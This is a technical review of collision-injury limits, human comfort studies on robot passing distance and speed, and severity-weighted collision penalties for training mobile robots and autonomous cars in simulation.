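In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) calculate how fast a robot arm may descend toward a hand on a table. The limit for a trapped hand is 140 N and the stiffness is 75,000 N/m, so the hand may absorb only 0.13 J. If the arm has an effective mass of 15 kg, it may move at no more than 0.13 m/s. The limit for a brief impact is 280 N, which allows 0.26 m/s if the hand still can't move, and about 1.3 m/s if the hand is free and has a mass of 0.6 kg. The speed allowed for the free hand is ten times the 0.13 m/s allowed for the trapped hand.

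Trapping is worse than a free impact because a body part pinned against a wall or door frame can't recoil, so all of the robot's energy goes into compressing it. The force also continues after the impact, and people tolerate a lasting force less well than a brief one. Zanella and colleagues calculated average speed limits for a light industrial arm, the Franka Emika Panda, with and without a risk of trapping.

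| Body region | Free to recoil, m/s | Possibly trapped, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Lower leg | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Hand and fingers | 2.21 | 0.57 |

They also point out that the official method underestimates the risk to a trapped body part, most of all the neck, hands and arms. It lowers the permitted force when a part is trapped, but still calculates the energy as if the part could recoil.

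Measured forces don't follow the formula closely either. Svarny and colleagues drove two robot arms into a force gauge and found that the impact force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another. The official formula was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 60 impacts, all at 0.4 m/s, averaged 98 N with a standard deviation of 44 N. Part of this variation is specific to arms, whose effective mass changes with their posture. A wheeled base should produce more consistent forces, though these studies didn't test one.

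Most of these limits mark the point where contact starts to hurt, which is well short of injury. Zanella and colleagues defend using pain as a cautious substitute for injury, since pain begins at lower loads than even mild injury and good data on mild injury hardly exist. For a penalty, this means a collision at twice the limit is unpleasant and perhaps bruising, but not necessarily harmful.

### Where the limits stand in the standards

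The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published these limits in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016). ISO confirmed the specification in 2022 and still lists it as published. In June 2025 ISO marked it for revision, but the catalogue shows that a project to replace it was abandoned.

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2, in February 2025, and Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of the new edition contains the same contact limits. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the companion standard for the robots themselves, ISO 10218-1, also includes requirements from the old specification.

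These limits do not cover a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. ISO (2025) excludes service robots that the public can reach, hazards from the mobility of arms mounted on mobile platforms, and any place open to the public or to non-working adults. The 2016 specification says its principles can be useful for other robots, so a designer can borrow the limits, but staying within them does not show that a robot is safe for a toddler or an 85-year-old.

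### Crash tests with child and adult dummies

More direct evidence comes from a car-crash laboratory in Switzerland, where Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, used a rail system to drive a mobility robot called Qolo into crash dummies. The robot weighed 60 kg alone, about as much as some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. The child dummy represented a three-to-five-year-old and weighed 15 kg. The adult dummy represented an average American man. The robot struck the child dummy 14 times, on the head, chest or lower legs, and the adult dummy five times on the lower leg.

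The speeds were about 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The highest is a relative speed that an indoor robot could reach by moving at 1.6 m/s and colliding with someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. A penalty based only on the robot's own speed would account for about a quarter of the energy in that collision.

Sensors in the dummies recorded acceleration, force and chest compression, which the researchers converted into probabilities of injury using methods from car safety. For the head, they used the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which takes the head's average acceleration over the worst interval of up to 15 milliseconds, raises it to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the length of the interval. A "serious" injury is at least level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Car-safety assessors regard a 5% chance of such an injury as acceptable and a 20% chance as the upper limit.

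| Relative speed | Child's head, HIC | Child's chest, chance of serious injury | Adult's shin, chance of fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | not significant | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | not significant | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 32% (60 kg robot), 51% (133 kg robot) | 33.2% |

An HIC of 549 corresponds to a 14% chance of serious head injury. At the same speed, the child also had about a 20% chance of a serious neck injury. The adult was much less likely to suffer a life-threatening injury, mainly because the robot reached only his legs. This is a strong reason to make a severity-weighted penalty depend on who is hit as well as how fast the robot is moving.

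The chest results fit the reduced-mass formula quite well. Adding the passenger more than doubled the robot's weight, but for a collision with a 15 kg child it raised the reduced mass only from 12 to 13.5 kg. Peak force barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.27 kN, and chest compression rose from 23.4 to 27.6 mm. Paez-Granados and Billard also fitted a computer model to the head impacts. In that model, the robot's weight made little difference to the risk above 20 kg, but the risk fell substantially below 10 kg.

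The robot's surface mattered much more. In the model, replacing nylon with rubber cut the head injury criterion (HIC) by up to 93% at the same speed. Two robots with the same learned behaviour but different bumpers could therefore need quite different penalties.

These probabilities are less precise than they look. Most conditions had a single run, and the researchers scaled adult injury curves to fit a child because data on injured children are scarce. There were also no tests between 1.5 and 3.1 m/s, the range where the danger to children appears. The model covers this range, but its results are more pessimistic than the dummy's. It gives a 5% chance of skull fracture at 1.41 m/s, although the dummy's HIC at 1.5 m/s was only 44. It also predicts concussion in children under 18 kg from a vehicle moving at 0.15 m/s, though that speed may not include the child's own walking speed.

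### Cuts from edges and corners

Crash dummies measure blunt impacts and can't be cut. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied cuts using pigs' feet in place of human hands. A pendulum carrying a metal wedge, a pointed corner or a thin sheet swung into a foot mounted on a second pendulum free to swing back. The team ran 720 impacts with robot masses of 3 to 9 kg and speeds of 0.25 to 2 m/s.

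Across the whole speed range, the corner cut the skin in 54% to 63% of impacts, depending on the mass behind the foot. Below 0.5 m/s, it cut the skin in 17% of impacts with the heavier foot and none with the lighter one, and the wedge and the sheet caused no cuts. Causing an injury took more than twice the mass and speed that it did in the group's earlier tests, where the foot could not recoil. This supports a separate, larger penalty for trapping.

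In a follow-up, *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 glancing impacts at 45° and 70° to the skin. The chance of injury was 11% at 45° and 19% at 70°, and a comparison with the 2024 data suggests that head-on impacts cause injury at less than half the energy of glancing ones. The impactor's shape made an even larger difference. The skin stayed free of cuts and abrasions up to 0.78 J with the corner, 1.10 J with the sheet and 2.68 J with the wedge.

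Higher energy brought worse injuries on average. At 70°, the median energy was 4.7 J for impacts that did no harm, 7.8 J for those needing first aid and 9.9 J for those needing a doctor. But these groups overlapped heavily. Half of the harmless impacts had at least six times the energy of the weakest impact that broke the skin. Energy is therefore a reasonable guide to the average severity of many collisions, but judging a single collision well also requires knowing the shape of the contact.

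Pig skin is tough, so the researchers expect human thresholds to be no higher than those for pig skin. The metal edges they used make the test harsh for a robot with a rounded shell but fair for one carrying a tray or a sheet-metal box.

### Which measure of harm to use

Researchers disagree about what to measure, and their choice determines how steeply a penalty should rise with speed. In the spring model, doubling the speed doubles the peak force and quadruples the energy. In the Swiss tests, increasing the speed from 1.0 to 3.1 m/s multiplied the energy by 9.6 and the head injury criterion (HIC) by 55, so HIC grew roughly as speed to the power of 3.5. The estimated chance of a broken shin rose only by a factor of 4.3. The same tests could therefore justify a penalty that is nearly proportional to speed or one that rises much faster than speed squared.

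The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) has drawn the most criticism. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes a large experimental study of robot impacts in which researchers concluded that HIC is badly suited to such impacts and proposed contact force instead, as an indicator of broken bones. HIC depends only on how sharply the head accelerates, so a robot that slowly crushes a head against a wall would score close to zero. The paper also describes tests in which a 200 kg robot ran into a child dummy fixed to a wall, and which used chest compression to supplement the head and neck criteria. HIC still seems useful for a fast blow to a head that is free to move, the case for which Paez-Granados and Billard used it.

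Force is also an imperfect measure of severity because it ignores the area over which it acts. A 100 N push from a flat bumper is a nudge, but the same push from a screw head could puncture skin. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) therefore uses peak contact pressure to estimate the injury risk from soft robots. Kirschner and colleagues make a similar argument for energy density, the energy divided by the contact area. People who agree on the standard can still disagree about how to apply it. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) sets out four readings of that specification for the same sudden impact on a body part that can't move away.

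Energy has practical advantages as a measure of collision severity. Zanella and colleagues note that in tests on skull bone, the energy needed to break the bone varied less with loading speed than peak force did. Calculating energy also doesn't require a detailed model of the contact. But they also point out that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results.

For a robot that learns in simulation, reduced-mass energy at the relative speed is probably the measure to use, for practical reasons. A simulator that represents people as discs has speeds and can easily be given masses, but it has no skin, bumpers or contact areas from which to calculate pressure, so this is the best measure it can produce without inventing data. The designer can adjust it for the body part, the person's age and the risk of trapping. For children's heads at high speed, the HIC results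 suggest that even a penalty proportional to the square of the speed may be too low.

### Harm that these measures leave out

The largest omission is the fall after the impact. Paez-Granados and Billard let the dummies drop onto concrete, and in 7 of 14 trials with the child and 1 of 3 with the adult, hitting the ground would probably have caused a serious head injury. This happened after slow collisions as well as fast ones. The outcome depended on how the body landed, and the dummies that landed shoulder first avoided such injuries. A dummy can't take a step to catch itself, so the tests show how bad a fall can be but not how often a push causes one. A healthy adult would often stay upright after a push that would knock over an older person. Since a gentle push can end in a fatal fall, the fixed part of a collision penalty has to reflect that danger as well as the rudeness of bumping into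 someone.

Frail people are also missing from the data behind the contact limits. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and the adult crash dummy represented a man of average build. Paez-Granados and Billard had hoped to test a female dummy but could not get one with the necessary sensors. They cite fracture risks 1.68 times higher for men over 70 and 1.89 times higher for women over 70.

A third gap is repeated light contact, since all of these experiments test one impact at a time. A robot that brushes the same nurse's ankle 20 times a day stays within every limit described here. Zanella and colleagues say that the strain of prolonged or repeated loading has received little attention in standards.

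Legged robots can also injure people by falling on them, a hazard that depends little on how fast the robot is travelling. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving people and humanoid robots into 12 types, and the most common, with 18 events, is the robot falling onto someone. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.8 m above the floor releases about 470 J when it topples, even from a standstill.

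### A candidate penalty curve

A penalty can be based on how far a collision exceeds the contact limits. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define a safety margin as 1 minus the ratio of the contact force to its limit, and note that energy can be treated the same way. The curve below uses the energy ratio. It is only an illustration, and nobody has trained a robot on it or checked it against injuries.

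The speed limits from Zanella and colleagues imply that a lower leg may absorb about 0.55 J in a free impact. (With the official estimate of the arm's mass, 5.5 kg, the limit is 0.46 m/s, and the leg counts as 75 kg.) For a trapped leg the permitted force is half as large, so the permitted energy is a quarter, or about 0.14 J. Taking the standard penalty of 0.25 as the fixed part gives

penalty = 0.25 × (1 + E / E_limit).

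The table applies this to a 20 kg robot. The middle column replaces the energy ratio with its square root, which is the force ratio in the spring model.

| Relative speed | Free leg, energy ratio | Free leg, force ratio | Trapped leg, energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest touch | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.1 | 0.72 | 4.8 |
| 1 m/s | 3.8 | 1.2 | 18 |
| 2 m/s | 15 | 2.1 | 73 |

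At 1 m/s the robot puts about 14 times the permitted energy into a free leg, so the fixed part of the penalty hardly matters. Below about 0.27 m/s the contact stays within the pain limit and the fixed part dominates. A child would need a lower limit because the robot may hit the chest or head, but there are no pain thresholds for children to calculate it from.

The injury data determine how the penalty rises with speed, but not how large it should be compared with the reward for reaching the goal. If a robot chooses between crossing and giving up, with no discounting and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the energy version of the penalty would still let it set off at 1 m/s with up to a 21% chance of hitting a free leg. Lowering that limit to 1% would require a penalty of 99, which means multiplying the whole curve by about 26. The penalty for the lightest touch would then be 6.4 times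 the reward for reaching the goal.

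## What studies with people say about distance and speed

Most encounters between robots and people end without contact, so designers can't use injury data to decide how to penalise them. The evidence for a proximity penalty comes mainly from experiments in which a robot drives past volunteers, who then rate how comfortable they felt. On the whole, comfort rises with distance and falls with speed. Results conflict on whether a robot should pass in front of someone or behind, which matters for any penalty that depends on direction.

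### Hall's zones

The usual starting point is *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), by the anthropologist Edward Hall. Hall used observations and interviews to describe four circular zones around a person. People embrace and whisper within 45 cm of each other. They are within arm's length from 45 cm to 1.2 m, hold most conversations between 1.2 and 3.5 m, and speak in public from further away. Hall accepted that these distances vary greatly between cultures and individuals.

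Designers still use zones of this kind. Soualhi and colleagues, for example, build their closeness cost from zones around each person in the robot's field of view. But Hall was describing how people position themselves to interact, and a cleaning robot driving down a corridor isn't there to interact with anyone.

People also don't consistently treat robots as they treat other people. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which about 40% of participants were comfortable with a robot closer than 45 cm, perhaps because they didn't see it as a social being. In another experiment it cites, older people stopped a small humanoid robot at 1.6 to 1.8 m, much further away than people usually stand to talk.

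### Comfort as a curve

Neggers and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology measured how comfortable people felt as a robot passed them. Twenty people stood still in a laboratory while Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 m tall, drove past at 0.35 m/s. It passed in front of them, behind them or on either side, with 50, 70 or 90 cm between its centre and theirs. Another 21 people did the same with a boxy industrial vehicle. The vehicle was wider, so the researchers added 10 cm to each distance to keep the gap similar. After each of 24 passes, participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7.

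The researchers fitted the ratings with an upside-down bell curve,

C = 1 + a(1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)),

where C is comfort and d is the distance between centres. Comfort starts at 1, rises most steeply where d equals σ, and levels off at 1 + a. The values of σ ranged from 36 to 50 cm.

| Side of the pass | Mean rating, humanoid | Mean rating, vehicle | Curve levels off at, humanoid | Curve levels off at, vehicle |
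|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 5.47 | 5.36 | 7.15 | 6.62 |
| Right | 4.94 | 5.05 | 7.15 | 6.39 |
| Left | 4.69 | 4.97 | 7.04 | 6.39 |
| Back | 4.19 | 4.87 | 4.92 | 5.58 |

The curves are reliable only over the distances that participants experienced. Outside that range, the humanoid's curves rise above the top of the scale on three sides, and they give a humanoid passing behind someone a rating no better than 4.9, however far away it is.

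The two robots' curves did not differ significantly, which suggests that size matters less at the same distance. This is weak evidence, since the robots also differed in shape and the groups were small. Perceived weight may matter more. In *The influence of robot descriptions and distraction on proxemics* (2025), people who thought the robot was heavier felt less safe near it.

The Eindhoven group then tested people who were walking. In the first experiment of *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022), 32 people walked down a 2.2 m wide corridor while Pepper came the other way at 0.35 m/s. The distance between centres ranged from 50 to 130 cm. Mean comfort was 4.1 at 50 cm and 6.7 at 110 cm, and beyond 90 cm an extra 10 cm made no significant difference. Comfort reached 6 at about 80 cm, but the researchers say they chose 6 arbitrarily. Comfort changed gradually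 with distance, without a sharp threshold, so the minimum comfortable distance depends on how much discomfort the designer will accept.

The ratings also depended on what participants had just experienced. The fitted curve reached a rating of 6 at about 90 cm when the robot came closer on each trial, and at about 69 cm when it moved further away on each trial. People were probably comparing each pass with the previous one. Changing the order of the trials shifted that distance by 21 cm, about as much as the 20 cm discomfort distance in the standard reward.

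### In front or behind

Participants in the standing experiments said they disliked the robot passing behind them because they could hear it, and even feel the floor vibrate, but couldn't see where it was going. The walking experiments produced a similar result. In the second, 21 people rated passes from the front 5.5 on average and overtaking from behind 4.6. Overtaking also scored lower when speed and distance were the same.

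*Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* (2025) reports the opposite result. Participants wanted more distance when the robot came from the front. The difference may come from how the robot moved. A robot that drives towards someone's face could hit them, while one that crosses in front at a fixed distance clearly won't. If so, no single shape drawn around a person will fit both cases, and the penalty needs to depend on the robot's heading as well as its position.

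Neggers and colleagues suspected that distracted people might not notice a robot behind them, which would make their result an artefact of asking people to concentrate on the robot. The 2025 study of distraction gives some reason to doubt this, since discomfort was highest among people with several distractions at once and lowest among those with none.

### Speed and the time left to react

The second walking experiment used an industrial vehicle at 0.35, 0.8, 1.25 and 1.7 m/s. Comfort generally fell as speed rose, and the curve became lower and wider, so a faster robot needed more room for the same rating. But at passing distances of 80 cm or more, people were more comfortable with 0.8 m/s than with 0.35 m/s, possibly because having to wait for the slow robot to finish each run annoyed them.

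Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *No Need for Speed?*, tested much higher speeds. A delivery robot drove straight at 26 people in a corridor, at 1 to 7 miles per hour (0.45 to 3.1 m/s), and they stepped through an open door when they no longer felt comfortable or safe. The average distance at which they moved rose from 1.5 m at the lowest speed to 4.6 m at the highest. Converted to metric units, the fitted line is

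distance in metres = 0.93 + 1.2 × speed in m/s.

People wanted a distance of a little under a metre plus however far the robot travels in 1.2 seconds. Individuals varied widely, and speed explained only about a third of the variation. Even so, the discomfort distance for a robot coming straight at someone should clearly grow with its speed rather than stay fixed. At 1 m/s, people wanted an estimated 2.1 m, about ten times the standard 0.2 m.

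Here too, people were less comfortable with the robot at its slowest speed, giving it an average of 5.5 out of 7 at 1 mph and 5.8 at 2 mph. The speed they said they preferred averaged 3.6 mph (1.6 m/s), slightly above walking pace. These results favour a penalty that is lowest at a moderate speed over one that always rewards going slower.

The same researchers showed videos of the approach to 74 people, who pressed a button when they would have stepped aside. At 1 mph they pressed it at 5.1 m, more than three times the distance in the corridor, and at 7 mph they pressed it at 9.1 m, twice the corridor distance. Some of the difference arose because the camera was moving forward while the people in the corridor stood still, but a robot designed using the video distances would stay much too far from people.

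If people want a certain amount of time before a robot could reach them, time to collision may describe their discomfort better than distance does. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) compared six measures as predictors of comfort. Thirty-two volunteers each walked towards a robot five times in a hallway 3.2 m wide. Half met the robot at 1.4 m/s and rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, while the other half met it at 2.8 m/s and averaged 3.6. Comfort correlated most strongly with a form of time to collision that divides distance by closing speed, which gives a value even when the robot and the person would miss each other. Minimum distance and speed came next, but all the correlations were moderate at best. Comfort rose sharply at a minimum distance of around 0.5 m and more slowly beyond it.

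In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), the same three researchers added this measure to a social force model that steered a robot. Walkers found the robot more comfortable with the modified model than with the ordinary one, but it also moved more slowly, which may explain some of the improvement. They rated both versions worse than a remote-controlled robot, apparently because the human operator steered more smoothly.

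Predictability seems to matter as well. In *Comfortable crossing strategies for robots*, people whose path crossed a robot's were most comfortable when it kept going straight or stopped, and less comfortable when it changed direction. In a pilot for *Look Further* (2026), ten people watched a robot move to the side of a corridor as it approached. They felt that moving aside at 6 m was too late, and some found 10 m confusing, so the designers chose 8 m. A penalty that starts at 0.2 m gives a robot little reason to move aside as early as 8 m.

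### Whether people get used to robots

There is little sign so far that discomfort fades quickly. If it did, designers could train robots for experienced users and accept some unease at first. In the hallway trials, average comfort was 3.84 on the first pass and 3.81 on the fifth. It fell slightly in the slower group and rose slightly in the faster one, but neither trend was significant. Song and colleagues found no effect of previous experience with robots. However, five passes in one session are a poor guide to how a nurse feels after meeting the same robot every day for a year, and none of these experiments followed people for that long.

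### Centres, surfaces and the standard 0.2 metres

The Eindhoven distances are measured between centres, but the standard discomfort distance in training rewards is measured between surfaces, so the two are easy to compare incorrectly. For Pepper and an average participant, the researchers convert 80 cm between centres into about 36 cm between surfaces. The usual simulated discs, with a radius of 0.3 m, are wider than Pepper and most participants. The table compares the two kinds of distance, with comfort averaged over the two fitted curves from the Pepper corridor.

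| Between centres | Real gap, Pepper and person | Gap between simulated discs | Comfort, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.06 m | overlap, counted as a collision | 4.2 |
| 0.6 m | 0.16 m | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 m | 0.26 m | 0.1 m | 5.6 |
| 0.8 m | 0.36 m | 0.2 m | 6.0 |
| 0.9 m | 0.46 m | 0.3 m | 6.3 |
| 1.1 m | 0.66 m | 0.5 m | 6.6 |

In simulation, the standard penalty starts at exactly the distance where walkers rated their comfort with a slow Pepper at 6 out of 7. This is presumably a coincidence, but it makes 0.2 m a less reckless choice than it looks, and a robot that kept to it at 0.35 m/s would seldom bother people much. The oversized discs used in simulation provide this margin, which seems to be unplanned. If a robot instead measures the gap to a person's actual body, the margin disappears, and the comfort rating is about 5.2 at 0.2 m and about 4.6 at 0.1 m.

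Simulated robots also usually travel at around 1 m/s, nearly three times Pepper's speed, and the speed experiments suggest that they need more room. The standard distance is therefore about right for a small, slow robot passing to one side, too short for a faster one, and much too short for a head-on approach. The standard penalty rises in a straight line as the robot gets closer, whereas the fitted discomfort falls gradually with distance and is still a quarter of its value at contact when the centres are 80 cm apart.

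Papers don't always give the details needed for such conversions. For a meta-analysis of the distances people keep from robots, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had to estimate some values from figures or get them by email.

### RLSLM: a penalty from a model of human behaviour

A designer could turn the fitted curve directly into a penalty. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *RLSLM*, used a richer formula called the social locomotion model, which two of them had earlier helped to develop from behavioural experiments. It gives the discomfort between a robot and a person as

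F = I_robot × I_person / d².

Each I is the social influence of either the robot or the person. It has a fixed part, a part that is largest straight ahead and zero to the side and behind, and a part that depends on body width. The program divides F by 10.18, caps the result at 1, and adds up the values for everyone nearby. With distances in metres, a robot and a person facing each other 1 m apart produce a discomfort of 0.23, which reaches the cap at 0.48 m. If the person turns their back, the discomfort at 1 m drops to 0.16.

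At each 45 cm step, the robot gains up to 1 for progress, loses 1 for energy, and loses 0.5 times the discomfort value. Reaching the goal earns 500. The printed equation adds the discomfort instead of subtracting it, which would reward the robot for crowding people. This must be a misprint, because the robot took wider detours when the researchers raised the discomfort weight. They considered the robot overly conservative at a weight of 2.

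In a test of RLSLM, 30 students and staff aged 18 to 29 wore virtual-reality headsets and stood still while a virtual agent walked around them. The agent followed paths from RLSLM or from one of two older planners with hand-written rules. RLSLM averaged 4.21 out of 5 for comfort, 1.12 more than the better of the other two. The difference is large, but neither older planner was a learned policy, so the experiment can't show whether RLSLM's elaborate formula is better than a plain distance penalty in the same training program.

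The formula also leads the robot to pass behind people, which the Eindhoven participants disliked. In 42 scenes with one person, the trained agent passed in front in only 5, compared with 23 when the researchers removed the part of the formula that depends on direction. The high ratings in virtual reality don't show that people would accept this from a real robot, because the Eindhoven participants complained about sounds and vibrations from a machine they couldn't see, and a virtual agent doesn't make the floor vibrate. Until someone compares both routes with a real robot, designers have no firm basis for making the penalty larger on one side. Whether robots train well with such a penalty can be tested separately in simulation.

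RLSLM's reward has no separate collision penalty either. The cap limits the penalty for walking straight through someone to 0.5 per step, half the energy penalty for one step. A designer who borrows the formula would need to add a penalty for contact.

### SocNavGym: a penalty learned from people's judgements

Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *SocNavGym*, replaced the formula with a neural network trained on people's opinions of social scenes. The network receives the positions and movements of the robot and everyone around it, along with who is talking to whom or looking at what. It returns a score from 1 for no disturbance to 0 for extreme disturbance. The robot's penalty at each step is 1 minus this score, multiplied by a weight. Unlike a plain distance penalty, this can penalise a robot for driving between two people in conversation even if it stays well clear of both. A network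 of this type can also map comfort across a whole room in 0.045 seconds (*Generation of Human-aware Navigation Maps using Graph Neural Networks*, 2020).

For comparison, Kapoor and colleagues trained the same kind of robot on a standard reward with a discomfort distance of 0.6 m. Their formula appears to use the distance between centres for collisions and between surfaces for discomfort, so the 0.6 m is ambiguous. Each robot trained for 50,000 episodes and then completed 100 test runs in each of three simulated rooms.

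| Room | Penalty | Timeouts | Collisions with people | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Distance formula | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| One person | Learned | 26% | 2% | 6% |
| Two groups | Distance formula | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| Two groups | Learned | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Groups that form and break up | Distance formula | 53% | 1% | 13% |
| Groups that form and break up | Learned | 4% | 1% | 1% |

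In the two busier rooms, the robot trained with the learned penalty was far more useful. It also scored better on the distance formula's measure of discomfort, which it had not trained on. But it hit people in six of the 100 runs in the second room, where the other robot hit nobody, so a good model of disturbance doesn't guarantee few collisions. Kapoor and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the trained robots, so the claim that the learned penalty makes robots more considerate depends on the network's scores and on distances.

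Both projects still needed a hand-picked weight to balance comfort against progress. People's ratings on a seven-point scale can show that one pass is more pleasant than another, but not how many seconds of delay a point of comfort is worth.

### Injuries, crowds and people nobody asked

How comfortable people feel around a robot is a poor guide to how badly it could injure them. Song's participants preferred a robot that travels at about 1.6 m/s on average. At that speed, a 20 kg robot that hit someone's leg would transfer more than 35 times the energy that the contact limits for industrial robots permit. People can be relaxed about such a robot because they expect it to miss them, and in these experiments it always did. A proximity penalty based on people's ratings therefore can't replace a severity-weighted penalty for collisions.

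Most of the experiments also put one robot and one person in an otherwise empty corridor or laboratory, where the person had nothing to do except notice the robot. In a busy station, people may accept a gap of 30 cm because everyone else is that close too, or they may dislike the robot more because they have nowhere to go. The corridor ratings don't show which is true. People may not keep to the planned distance either. When the Eindhoven vehicle's planned distance was only 60 cm, walkers moved away by an extra 12 cm on average, so some of the comfort they reported came from their own avoidance.

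Most participants were young adults connected with universities. The average age was 24 in Eindhoven's second walking experiment and 26 in the hallway trials, and the youngest participant in the real-robot experiments that give ages was 17. Volunteers also tend to like robots. Those in the hallway trials rated their trust in robots at 3.84 out of 5 beforehand, which Jafari and colleagues treat as a bias. Even within these groups, people differed widely. At 50 cm from Pepper, the standard deviation was 1.75 points on a seven-point scale, so a penalty fitted to the average leaves many people uncomfortable. The average may also be wrong for a care home. The older people who stopped a humanoid at 1.6 to 1.8 m kept it about twice as far away as the 80 cm that satisfied Eindhoven's walkers, although the humanoid was coming to talk to them rather than passing by.

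## Simulation experiments on penalties weighted by severity

Injury tests and comfort ratings can suggest a penalty, but only training a robot with it shows what the robot learns. Researchers have tried severity-weighted penalties in simulation since at least 2017, grading them by impact speed, by whom the robot hits or by whether the robot was at fault. Most of these studies report fewer or milder collisions, but it is hard to tell whether the grading was responsible, because they usually also change the inputs or the network, or add other rewards. A fair test would train two policies in the same way except for how the penalty varies between collisions, and one study from 2019 comes close.

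### Impact speed and injury risk

In 2017, Chae and colleagues built a braking system whose collision penalty has a large fixed part and a small part that grows with the square of the car's speed. In their simulation, a car approached a pedestrian at 10 to 60 km/h and could brake at three strengths or not at all. They ran 10,000 tests at each time to collision, which is how many seconds away the car was when the pedestrian stepped out. The car never collided at 1.5 seconds or more. It collided in 0.7% of runs at 1.3 seconds, 19% at 1.1 seconds and 61% at 0.9 seconds. Chae and colleagues attribute these collisions to the car going too fast for even full braking to prevent them.

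A speed term should help most when a collision is unavoidable, but the paper reports only how often the car collided, not how fast it was going, and it has no run with a flat penalty. Its definition of a collision also makes severity hard to judge. The car "collides" when it crosses a line 3 m short of a crossing pedestrian, so a car that crosses the line at 7.6 m/s under full braking counts as colliding even though it would stop before reaching the person.

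Porav and Newman (2019) ran the missing comparison in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*. Their simulated car was 0.25 to 1.5 seconds from hitting a pedestrian or another car, at speeds of 1 to 30 m/s. Up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians were nearby, but only the simulated car could brake or swerve to avoid the collision. The policy controlled its steering and braking, using a coarse image of the street and a prediction of the next image. Each pixel in the street image was labelled by type, such as road, pedestrian or vehicle.

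The researchers trained one policy on a flat reward, which subtracts 1 for every pedestrian and every car occupant involved in a collision. They trained the other on a graded reward, which replaces each 1 with an estimated risk of death:

- for a pedestrian, 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v)), where v is the impact speed in km/h,
- for a car occupant, (0.621Δv / 71)⁴, where Δv is the change in the car's velocity in km/h.

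The pedestrian curve is based on data from 2,127 people involved in German road accidents, and the occupant curve on research into frontal crashes. The table shows the values of both curves at several speeds. The occupant values assume that the collision brings the car to a complete stop.

| Impact speed | Flat penalty per person | Graded, pedestrian | Graded, occupant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 | 0.0014 | under 0.0001 |
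| 10 m/s | 1 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 20 m/s | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 30 m/s | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Neither reward has a term for reaching a goal or saving time, which makes the penalties easier to compare. The graded penalties are smaller overall. In principle only the ratios between them matter, but very small rewards can affect how well a network trains.

Porav and Newman compared both policies with a car that brakes in a straight line and scored all three with the same injury formulas. The paper labels the figures below as percentage risks of severe injury.

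| Time to collision, speed | Pedestrian: braking only | Pedestrian: flat | Pedestrian: graded | Occupant: braking only | Occupant: flat | Occupant: graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 10 m/s | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | 5.40 | 2.46 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | 6.08 | 2.86 | 3.49 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 s, 10 m/s | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 |
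| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 s, 30 m/s | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0 |

With one second to react, both learned policies reduced the pedestrian's risk to zero, and the risk to occupants was at most 0.05% with the flat reward and 0.02% with the graded one. With 1.5 seconds, both policies reduced the risk to zero for everyone.

Averaged over the six rows, the pedestrian's risk was 2.4% with braking only, 1.2% with the flat reward and 1.1% with the graded reward. Most of the reduction therefore came from learning to steer as well as brake, and grading lowered the risk by only a further 14%. Grading helped occupants more, cutting their risk by about two thirds compared with the flat reward. It helped pedestrians most at 20 m/s with half a second left, where it more than halved their risk. At 30 m/s with half a second left, both groups were at higher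 risk under the graded reward than under the flat one.

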